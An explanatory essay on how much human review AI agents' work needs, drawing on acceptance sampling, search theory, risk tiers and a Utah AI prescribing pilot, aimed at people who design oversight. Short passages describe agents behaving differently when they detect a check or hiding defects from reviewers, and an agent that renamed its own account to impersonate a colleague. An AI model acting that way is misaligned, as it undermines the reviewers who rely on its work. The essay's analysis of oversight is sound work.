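Factories use samples to decide whether to accept deliveries of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks *n* randomly chosen items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most *c* are defective. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, traces the method to tables that Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The US military wrote its own sampling schemes during the Second World War so that it would not have to inspect every munition.

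The shop could treat each week's changes as a batch. A person would check 50 at random and release the batch only if they found no defects. The plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a batch passes at each possible defect rate. When the plan allows no defects, that chance is (1 − *q* × *d*)ⁿ, the probability that none of the checks finds a defect.

| Defect rate in the batch | Chance of passing, perfect reviewer | Chance of passing, reviewer who misses half |
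|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 60.5% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.7% |

If the shop can accept a 1% defect rate but not 5%, this plan is poor even with a perfect reviewer, because it holds back about four in ten of the acceptable batches. Manufacturers call the chance of holding back a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. By convention, they often aim for 5% and 10%, respectively. To get close to both, the inspector has to check more items and tolerate a few defects. In batches of 1,000, checking 134 items and allowing up to three defects passes about 97% of batches with a 1% defect rate and 8% of those with a 5% rate.

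A double sampling plan does about as well with less work on most batches. The inspector checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain four or fewer defective items. Double sampling is impractical when each test takes days, but a reviewer can usually start on the second sample the same afternoon.

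A software team can't return a rejected week of changes as it could a rejected delivery from a supplier. One option is to read every change and repair the defects it finds. *Attribute Sampling Plans* analyzes this approach for batches of 2,000, where a batch passes if a sample of 50 contains no more than two defects. The average defect rate after inspection is at most about 2.7%, whatever the rate before inspection, because the worst batches nearly always fail and are then inspected in full. This limit depends on inspectors finding every defect in a rejected batch. But reviewers who planned to read 50 changes will sometimes have to read 2,000, and they are least likely to read well when they have that many to get through.

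### Tightened and reduced inspection

When batches arrive steadily, inspectors can use earlier results to decide how strict to be. In the simplest scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they always check 20 items from each batch. Normal inspection allows one defect. After rejecting a batch, they switch to tightened inspection, which allows none, and they return to normal after the next accepted batch.

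| Defect rate | Always normal | Always tightened | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% pass | 67% pass | 92% pass |
| 8% | 52% pass | 19% pass | 28% pass |

Switching between normal and tightened inspection passes nearly as many good batches as normal inspection alone, and far fewer bad ones, with the same 20 checks. This works because a process that produces many defects fails inspection more often and so spends more time under the tightened rule.

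Reduced inspection means fewer checks after a good record. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a target of at most 1.5% defective, inspectors following the American standard normally check 125 items and accept the batch if no more than five are defective. Under tightened inspection, the limit is three. Under reduced inspection, they check 50 items and allow two defective ones. If three or four are defective, they still accept the batch but return to normal inspection. CodeRabbit has a similar rule for engineers who keep shipping risky changes without asking for a review.

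In a factory, these schemes also put pressure on the supplier, who loses money on returned batches. An agent loses nothing when a batch fails, so any improvement has to come from the people who configure the agent or the company that trains the model.

### Where agents' work breaks the assumptions

The standard definition of a batch requires its items to be made under uniform conditions. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, likewise says that in military testing the method applies only to a task that people repeat under the same conditions. Agents' work often doesn't fit this description.

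One problem is that defects come in clusters. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used automatic scanners to look for security weaknesses in 1,050 programs written by six models. A model tended to build a given feature, such as a login page, with the same weaknesses each time, even when the researchers reworded the request. Not all scanner warnings are real faults, but the repetition suggests that one flawed way of building a feature can produce many defects.

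If a reviewer picks individual changes at random from one finished batch, clustering does little harm to the estimate for that batch, but it can make the estimate a poor guide to the next one. Suppose most of the shop's 50 defects come from one misunderstanding about refunds, which the agents repeated throughout the payment code. The sample could correctly show a defect rate of about 5% for that week, but a week with no payment work might have almost no defects, and a week full of payment work might have a defect rate of 30%.

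Clustering also matters when the reviewer takes changes in groups, such as all the changes from a few long tasks. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike the members of a group are. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, uses it for animals grouped in pens and herds. If a reviewer checks 300 changes, ten from each of 30 tasks, and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 checks then provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the limit after a clean result rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only a rough approximation.

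One advantage of clusters is that a reviewer who finds the refund mistake once can search all the code for it, so checking a 5% sample may lead to repairing far more than 5% of the defects.

Findings from a sample also go out of date. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different kinds of bugs on the same task. Newer versions usually produce fewer bugs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that, on several measures, code quality differed more between agents than between agents and people. However, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for automation scripts and found largely the same security weaknesses, with only three unique to a single model. Perhaps models share some mistakes and differ in others. A team that replaces its model can't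 tell in advance which of its old findings still hold, so it is safer to start counting again. *Bellman Language Models* recommends the same when the mix of tasks changes.

Starting again takes a small team a long time. A team that checks 20 changes a week needs 15 weeks for 300 checks, and the model may have changed by then. The team could end up with several short clean runs on different versions, none long enough to support a low limit.

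The defect rate also depends on the size of the unit being counted, which can change. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. If five of 100 pull requests each contain one defect, the defect rate is 5%. If the agent splits the same work into 400 smaller pull requests and the five defects end up in different ones, the rate falls to 1.25%, but users get the same five defects. A team that compares defect rates over time needs a more stable unit, such as a completed feature or a thousand lines of code, though agents can inflate those counts too.

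Kaur gives an example of how unclear units limit what readers can learn. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, which suggests a rate of about 1.2% per prompt. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the published numbers don't show how often a user would receive a harmful response.

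An agent might also behave differently when it detects a check. Kaur points out that a clean test result is worth less if the model can recognize the test. Randomly sampling finished code offers some protection that an announced test doesn't, because the reviewer can choose the changes after the agent has written them, so the agent can't save its best work for the ones a person will read. This protection disappears if the choice is predictable, as when people always read payment code and never page layouts. Random sampling also doesn't help reviewers find defects that the agent has hidden well, and hiding defects lowers the detection rate for every change.

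### Random, stratified and risk-guided samples

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 50% said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. When people can read only some of the code, starting with the riskiest changes seems clearly better than picking at random.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 changes affect payments, and 25 of these are defective. The other 25 defective changes are among the remaining 900. A perfect reviewer has time to check 100 changes and could choose them in several ways.

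| How the reviewer chooses | Payment changes read | Other changes read | Defects found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all changes | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| At random, 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| Payment changes only | 100 | 0 | 25 |

A risk-guided sample of only the payment changes finds five times as many defects as a random sample of the same size. But the reviewer learns nothing about the other 900 changes, which contain half of the defects, and can't estimate the overall defect rate. Someone who assumed that the 25% defect rate among payment changes was typical would expect 250 defects across all 1,000 changes instead of 50.

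Taking a random sample from each group is called stratified sampling. It gives a separate defect rate for each group, and the team can combine these by weighting each by the group's share of all changes. Stevenson notes that this is more precise than simple random sampling when items within a group are similar and the groups differ. For agents' code, the groups could be parts of the product or different agents, since quality varies so much between agents. The best split also depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed defect could do.

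How well a risk-guided sample finds errors depends on how well the reviewer judges risk. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a draft picked the line with the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice, so it beat chance but still missed most of the errors. The experiment tested one model on one kind of document, so human reviewers of code could do better or worse.

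Automatic risk scores can also change in meaning without anyone noticing. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, sent outputs to human review when their score crossed a fixed threshold. The same threshold flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on how the researchers configured the system. Some of this variation may come from how they extracted the scores. Still, an organization could promise that a person reviews every uncertain output and end up reviewing almost none.

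People therefore still have to check some changes at random, including ones that look safe. If they read only what the score flags, they never see the dangerous changes it missed, and the score will seem to work however bad it is. *TensorBound* (2026) shows how to check for such misses. The researchers were collecting reports of a particular kind of software bug and had filtered out records that seemed irrelevant. Two people then independently read three random samples of 200 filtered-out records each and found zero, three and one that belonged in the collection. The filter had evidently made few mistakes, though even in the group where they found none, up to 1.5% of the records could have been wrongly filtered out.

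The two readers could not see what the filter had decided. A software team could copy this by mixing random low-risk changes into the reviewers' ordinary queue without labeling them. Reviewers who know that a change was rated low-risk will probably expect to find nothing and read it less carefully.

### Faults too rare for a sample

A random sample gives little protection against a fault that is very rare and very harmful. Suppose one change in 10,000 would expose every customer's account. A perfect reviewer who reads 300 random changes has a 3% chance of finding one. To conclude with 95% confidence that such changes are rarer than one in 10,000, a team would need to check 30,000 random changes and find none, or 60,000 if its reviewers miss half of the dangerous ones.

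Smaller clean samples provide very little evidence when harm is this rare. Kaur compares a harm rate of one in 1,000 with a rate half as high. A clean result on 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result is almost 14 times as likely under the lower one.

Testing the running program has the same limits, except that the sample is made up of hours of use or separate demands on the system instead of changes. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. These numbers hold only if the test cases resemble real use. Experts assessing the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had results from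 intensive testing, but the tests did not represent the demands the plant would make. They accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required.

Software that flies an aircraft can be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for this. Software that just meets the requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

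One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered is to feed the software inputs faster than it would receive them in use. This saves time if inputs normally arrive rarely and the software processes each one quickly. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. The shortcut doesn't help with flight software, which gets at least ten inputs a second. A person or program also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

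Another shortcut is to measure how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood adds that any repair can introduce a new fault, so the careful approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only testing done since the repair. That standard is hard to meet when agents change a program many times a day.

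Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the combined system for as long as they would have to run a single program.

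Many faults are this rare. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one machine, but with 5,000 machines running, users would meet it about once a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. A payment error that affects one order in 100,000 would probably escape any test the shop could realistically run, but it would still affect about 100 customers in ten million orders.

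Software may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood cites the good safety records of airliners as evidence that competent engineers can build such software and correctly judge its reliability beforehand. But they based that judgment on more than failure-free tests, and competent engineers have also been wrong, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

If the shop's worst case is exposed accounts, deliberately trying to break into them should be more informative than reading another few hundred random changes. Kaur gives an invented example of a search that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed search would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from the benchmark that distinguishes a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. To confirm the 90% figure, the team has to try the search on systems it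 knows to be unsafe, and Kaur found that AI laboratories almost never report the results of such trials.

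## How much checking is worth its cost, and which work should get it?

Even a team that knows its agents' defect rate has to decide how long to check each change. Checking usually finds fewer defects as it goes on. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo treats this decision as a search problem and measures every loss in minutes, which makes it possible to calculate when another minute of checking would save less time than it takes.

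### The last minute worth spending

In the model, a person receives a piece of AI-made work, called a draft, that contains a defect with probability *q*. If there is a defect, it takes *κ* minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

This formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily without learning more about where the target is. If *κ* is 5, they find 63% of defects in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

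A defect that the person finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes, which is more than *R*, and somebody else may have to spend them. The average total cost of a draft is therefore

*V* + *q* × *d* × *R* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *c*

Finding a defect saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start of a check, each minute finds about 1/*κ* of the defects, so it saves *q* × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if this is more than the one minute it takes, which means that the defect rate has to be above

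*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing a defect takes 10, and dealing with one that goes unnoticed takes 600. If fewer than 5/590 of the drafts, or about 0.85%, are defective, the person should use them unchecked.

Above the threshold, the person should keep checking until the next minute would save less than a minute. After *V* minutes, a share *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) of drafts still contain a defect that nobody has found. The time to stop is when that share has fallen to the threshold, which gives

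*V* = *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†)

For a 5% defect rate, this is 5 × ln(5.9), or about nine minutes. Without any checking, escaped defects would take up an average of 30 minutes per draft. A nine-minute check reduces the average total to about 14 minutes, including the check itself.

### Faster before cleaner

The table gives the best checking time at other defect rates, with the same costs.

| Defect rate | Best checking time | Share of defects found | Escaped per 1,000 drafts |
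|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The last column shows that as the defect rate falls from 30% to 2%, users still get just as many defects, because the person checks less. The improvement saves time instead, about 11.5 minutes for every tenfold drop in the defect rate. Users get fewer defects only once the rate is below 0.85%, when the person no longer checks at all.

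Making defects quicker to find reduces the number that escape. If better tests or clearer explanations halve *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the number of escaped defects both halve, and the best checking time for a 5% defect rate falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends review tools that make claims of correctness easy to challenge.

The escape rate is exactly constant only under Lijo's assumptions, which include at most one defect per draft and a fixed checking time. If the person instead stops checking a draft at the first defect, slightly more defects escape when the model is better, with about 6 per 1,000 drafts escaping when 30% of drafts are defective and 8.4 when 2% are.

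A larger problem is that *κ* may rise as agents improve, because the remaining defects are rarer and probably subtler. Suppose the defect rate falls from 10% to 2% while the average time to find a defect doubles to 10 minutes. The threshold also doubles, so about 17 defects per 1,000 drafts escape instead of 8.5. The average total cost still falls from about 18 minutes to 12, so the team would be right to call this an improvement by its own accounting, even though its users would encounter twice as many defects.

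### Too much trust and too little

Choosing the best checking time requires knowing *q*, and people can be wrong about it. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective, and three people with different beliefs about *q* check them.

| Believed defect rate | Checking time | Defects that escape per 1,000 drafts | Average total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85 | 52 minutes |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18 minutes |
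| 100% | 23.9 minutes | 0.8 | 25 minutes |

Believing that the agent is ten times better than it is leads to a loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 minutes for believing that it is ten times worse. Both mistakes change the checking time by 11.5 minutes, but too much trust lets through 76 more defects per 1,000 drafts, while the extra checking from too little trust can prevent at most the 8.5 that would escape with the right amount of trust.

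In general, someone who believes the defect rate is *q*/*m* loses *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking. The formula also applies when *m* is below 1, meaning they trust the agent too little. Underestimating the defect rate by a given factor loses more time than overestimating it by the same factor, so a team that is unsure of its agent's defect rate should lean toward the higher estimate.

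A person who trusts too much appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft, so a company that measures only speed will reward excessive trust. Lijo recommends that studies of time saved also include a blind audit of the finished work.

### Why 352 clean checks

A team may believe it can stop checking because its agent's defect rate is now below the 0.85% threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, it needs enough checks that find no defects. The rule of three puts the number at about 3/0.0085, and the exact calculation gives 352. This assumes that the checks all cover the same kind of work and catch every defect. The nine-minute check in the example catches only 83% of defects, so the team would need about 424 clean checks, which would take around 63 hours.

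An agent only slightly better than the threshold will usually fail this test. If 0.5% of its drafts are defective, it has a 17% chance of producing 352 clean ones in a row; at 0.1%, the chance is 70%. The team will therefore often keep checking for some time after it could have stopped, which is a less serious mistake than stopping too early.

The threshold also leaves out the value of what a team learns from checking. A team that stops checking entirely saves time on each draft but loses its only direct measurement of *q*, so it may not notice if the agent gets worse.

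### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs about companies' finances, each with nine figures from recent official filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

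When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted. But in 96% of the 120 reviews, it looked up either all nine lines or none. It usually checked none at an error rate of 2%, checked all nine about half the time at 5%, and always checked all nine at 10% and above.

The other test measured over-trust with 40 briefs, 30% of which had a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewer made some lookups in every review and caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to escaped errors, based on the values in the instructions. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, it described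 the rate as unverified and then made no lookups.

These results come from one AI model following explicit prices. They do not test people, who rarely know the prices and may respond to them quite differently. The experiment also could not test the constant escape rate, because a full check took only nine lookups and always found the error. No errors escaped at any error rate where the reviewer checked everything.

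Checking can also be a waste. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without an error. Sonnet checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write and Sonnet check cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. At these prices, about 67 clean audits are enough to justify dropping the review, and Haiku had 140.

### When the cost of a defect is someone else's, or unknown

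These results depend on *c*, the time lost to an escaped defect, which is the hardest of the numbers to know. The person who decides how long to check may also bear little of that loss. Suppose that only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the developer and the rest on customers and support staff. The threshold for the developer alone is then 5/50, or 10%, so a developer who considers only their own time will not check work with a 5% defect rate, even though nine minutes of checking would save everyone together about 16 minutes. Making the developer's team pay for the damage would correct this, if someone can trace the damage back to the team.

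For some defects, the damage has no realistic upper limit, and the formula then gives a checking time that looks far too short. If the loss from a defect rises a thousandfold to 600,000 minutes, the best checking time for a 5% defect rate rises only from 9 minutes to about 43. The increase is small because, in the model, a reviewer who keeps looking eventually finds every defect. If 5% of defects are ones the reviewer can't recognize, more reading won't catch them, and at 600,000 minutes each they would cause an average loss of 1,500 minutes per draft. Protection has to come from something other than review, such as not giving the agent access to the customer database.

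The formula for the number of clean checks is stricter. For harm equivalent to 600,000 minutes, a team would need about 360,000 clean checks before it could stop checking, so it would never collect enough for the most harmful work.

A team that doesn't know *c* can calculate the break-even value instead. Checking is worthwhile if *c* is greater than *R* + *κ*/*q*, which is 110 minutes at a 5% defect rate. The team then only has to judge whether it would lose more than 110 minutes to an escaped defect, not whether it would lose 400 or 4,000. At a defect rate of 0.1%, the break-even value is about 84 hours, and it is less obvious whether the loss would exceed that.

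Lijo applies similar reasoning to an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% were right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The time saved was worthwhile only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's work, which seems unlikely for most business advice.

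### Dividing forty hours of review

The model assumes that reviewers have enough time to give every change the review it needs. Usually they don't, and the team has to decide which changes get less.

In the shop example, 100 of the 1,000 changes are payment changes and contain 25 defects, while the other 900 contain another 25. If *κ* is 5 and every escaped defect results in the same loss of 600 minutes, the best checking times total 117 hours. In this example, the reviewers have 40 hours.

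| How the team divides 40 hours | Minutes per payment change | Minutes per other change | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 2.4 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Payment changes only | 24 | 0 | 25 |
| By the model | 12.3 | 1.3 | 21 |

The best division of review time leaves every change with the same chance of still containing a defect, about 2.1% here. If one group of changes had a higher chance, the team could catch more defects by moving a minute of review to that group. If payment defects did ten times as much harm as the others, the payment changes should get even more of the time. In general, a minute of checking is most valuable where defects are likely, harmful and quick to find.

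Reviewing an ordinary change in 1.3 minutes is unrealistic, because a reviewer needs longer than that just to understand what the change is for. When every check requires this initial time, it is better to read some ordinary changes properly and leave the rest unread, as most real schemes do.

### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of work that gets a set level of review based on how much harm a defect could do. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three tiers for banks and other regulated companies that use coding agents.

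| Tier | What people do | Example | Assumed share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release | Changing the rule for granting loans | 5–15% |
| 2 | Approve the release | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app | 15–25% |
| 3 | Respond if monitoring finds a problem | Adding a field to an internal log | 60–80% |

Fixed rules assign each task to a tier based on four properties: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the bank can undo the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is. If the system isn't confident about these, the task is supposed to go to tier 1.

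Kang's rules, as written, have gaps. Reversibility and data sensitivity count only for code that affects customers indirectly, so a purely internal script that permanently deletes former employees' records would go to tier 3. Effects on customers also come before uncertainty and links to other code in the rules, so an internal tool that connects directly to the loan rules goes to tier 1, while a customer-facing feature with the same connection goes to tier 2. This contradicts Kang's claim that higher risk never leads to less oversight. Applying every rule and using the strictest result would fix the ordering problem, but the deletion script needs its own rule.

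Kang estimates that a company with these tiers would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of unreviewed agents. That range is a weighted average of assumed numbers, not of data from any company. It also does not measure whether the tiers would catch more defects than the same hours of review spent differently.

The tiers reflect harm but not how often the agent makes mistakes. A team might find that its agent almost never gets payment code wrong but often breaks page layouts. The layouts could then deserve more review in total, even though each layout defect matters less.

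### Sending uncertain work to people

Another approach is to have people review the work most likely to be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) describes agents that copy the results of clinical trials into tables. The system flagged a table cell for human review when there were signs of a possible error, such as two agents disagreeing about it. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the total and held 40% of the errors, and reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of random cells would have raised it to 93%. Extending the review to 63.4% of cells brought accuracy to 98%, so the additional cells took three times as much work as the first group and raised accuracy slightly less.

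An agent's own confidence can also help decide which work a person should review, but some agents judge their own work much better than others do. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer questions about 750 hospital cases, such as whether a patient had developed kidney damage after a scan, and give their confidence in each answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which a person would review the answer, then tested that rule on the other half.

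On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target for agent and reviewer combined, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 was better at recognizing its own mistakes. In the second half, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

The exact size of the ten-percentage-point gap is less meaningful than it looks, because agents tend to give round numbers such as 90% or 95%. The researchers could therefore set the cutoff at only a few levels and often had to review more than the target required. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as another model for this reason, despite having better self-knowledge.

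Chatrath and colleagues had no people review the agents' work in this study, and instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time on the cases the agents sent them. GPT-5.4 would still meet the target if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 would if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. Reviewers could easily do worse than 90%, because they would get the cases the agents found hardest.

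The target was also low. For a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of each system's answers. So with these agents, confidence scores saved a lot of review only if an organization could accept about one wrong answer in five or six.

### Checking within a long task

An agent may work for hours on one task, while its reviewer can check the work only a few times. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when those checks should happen. In their model, an agent builds something in stages, such as the sections of a web page, without knowing exactly what the person wants. The longer it works without feedback, the further it drifts from the person's intent. Each check corrects much of the drift so far, but later checks take more effort because the person has more to read.

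If reading took no effort, it would be best to spread the checks almost evenly. When later checks take more effort, Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the task goes on. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the checks should come at the very beginning.

The proof assumes that the reviewer rereads everything at each check. A reviewer who reads only what is new reads each part only once, however the checks are arranged, and evenly spaced checks are again best. Coding tools usually show reviewers just the changes, so early checks may matter less in software than the theorem implies.

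Luo and Ding compared six checking schedules on ten web pages that an AI agent built in ten stages. A second AI model stood in for the human and also scored the finished pages out of 10. Luo and Ding set the cost of each check equal to its stage number.

| Stages with a check | Quality of the page | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 7.0 | 14 |
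| 2, 5, 8 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 6.6 | 24 |

The schedule with growing gaps, which had checks at stages 1, 3 and 6, did best, but the nearly even one, with checks at stages 2, 5 and 8, was too close to call worse. In a second experiment, the agent wrote the literature reviews for 40 research papers, and all five schedules with checks scored between 4.9 and 5.1. Checking late therefore did not always harm the result, but it meant reading 60% more text than in the best-scoring schedule.

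Failed tasks also suggest that early checks could be valuable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the causes of failure in 95 runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and the agents almost always ignored it.

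Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked during the wait could have stopped it. But early faults aren't always easy to spot when they happen. The researchers also studied only failures, so they can't say how many odd early decisions are harmless.

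Neither study helps much with actions nobody can undo, such as emailing every customer. Those still need step-by-step approval, however often people check other work.

### Utah's three stages

A team that starts by checking everything also needs a rule for when to check less. A prescribing pilot in Utah has one of the clearest such rules. In October 2026, Utah authorized an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The table adds the highest error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with no errors through the end of each stage.

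| Patients | The doctor's part | Limit on the error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Reviews a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

After 100 sound prescriptions, the AI could still be making mistakes with up to three in 100 patients. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. Both figures double if the doctors miss half of the mistakes. The first patients may also differ from later ones, particularly if people with simple cases are quicker to try a new service.

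A serious reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

If Lijo's example times applied to prescriptions, 100 clean reviews would justify dropping review only where a mistake takes less than about three hours to fix, and 500 only where it takes less than about 14 hours. Mistakes with acne creams may well be that quick to fix. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the one-year pilot covers only topical treatments, which patients can usually stop using. That limit on what the AI may prescribe probably protects patients more than the first 500 reviews do. The same three stages would be far too short for a drug that can cause permanent damage.

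The pilot also addresses harm to people outside the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output. This gives Nolla a financial reason to keep checking that output, if patients can tell when the AI has harmed them.

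### When to go back to full review

The weekly sample has to catch any later decline, and a small sample does so slowly. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5% and a doctor reviews ten prescriptions a week. The doctor has a 40% chance of seeing a mistake in any given week, so finding the first one takes two and a half weeks on average. If the AI treats 400 patients a week, about 50 will have received a wrong prescription by then.

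Some events should bring back full review without waiting for sampled checks to reveal a problem. Kang's scheme immediately moves a task to a stricter tier after a security incident, a monitoring anomaly, a change in the rules or an extension of the agent's work. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of cases changes substantially, so an updated model should be tested again as if it were a new prescriber.

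Under Kang's rules, review is loosened more slowly than it is tightened. Loosening requires at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the compliance department's approval. This caution makes sense because too much trust does more harm than too little. But 20 releases is a very short record. An agent that gets 10% of its releases wrong still has a 12% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row, and such a record can't rule out a defect rate of nearly 14%.

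The right response to an ordinary mistake in the sample is harder to decide. If any mistake triggered full review, a good system with an error rate of 0.5% and 20 checks a week would return to full review about every ten weeks. A more workable rule would allow one minor mistake in every 100 checks and return the system to full review after a second. A system with a 0.5% error rate would fail that test 9% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would fail it 96% of the time. A single mistake that could seriously hurt someone should be enough to trigger full review.

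Someone also needs the authority to make the decision. In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state's AI policy office, which had granted the exemption, declined to suspend the pilot and found that it was operating safely. The office may have been right, but it was judging a program it had approved.

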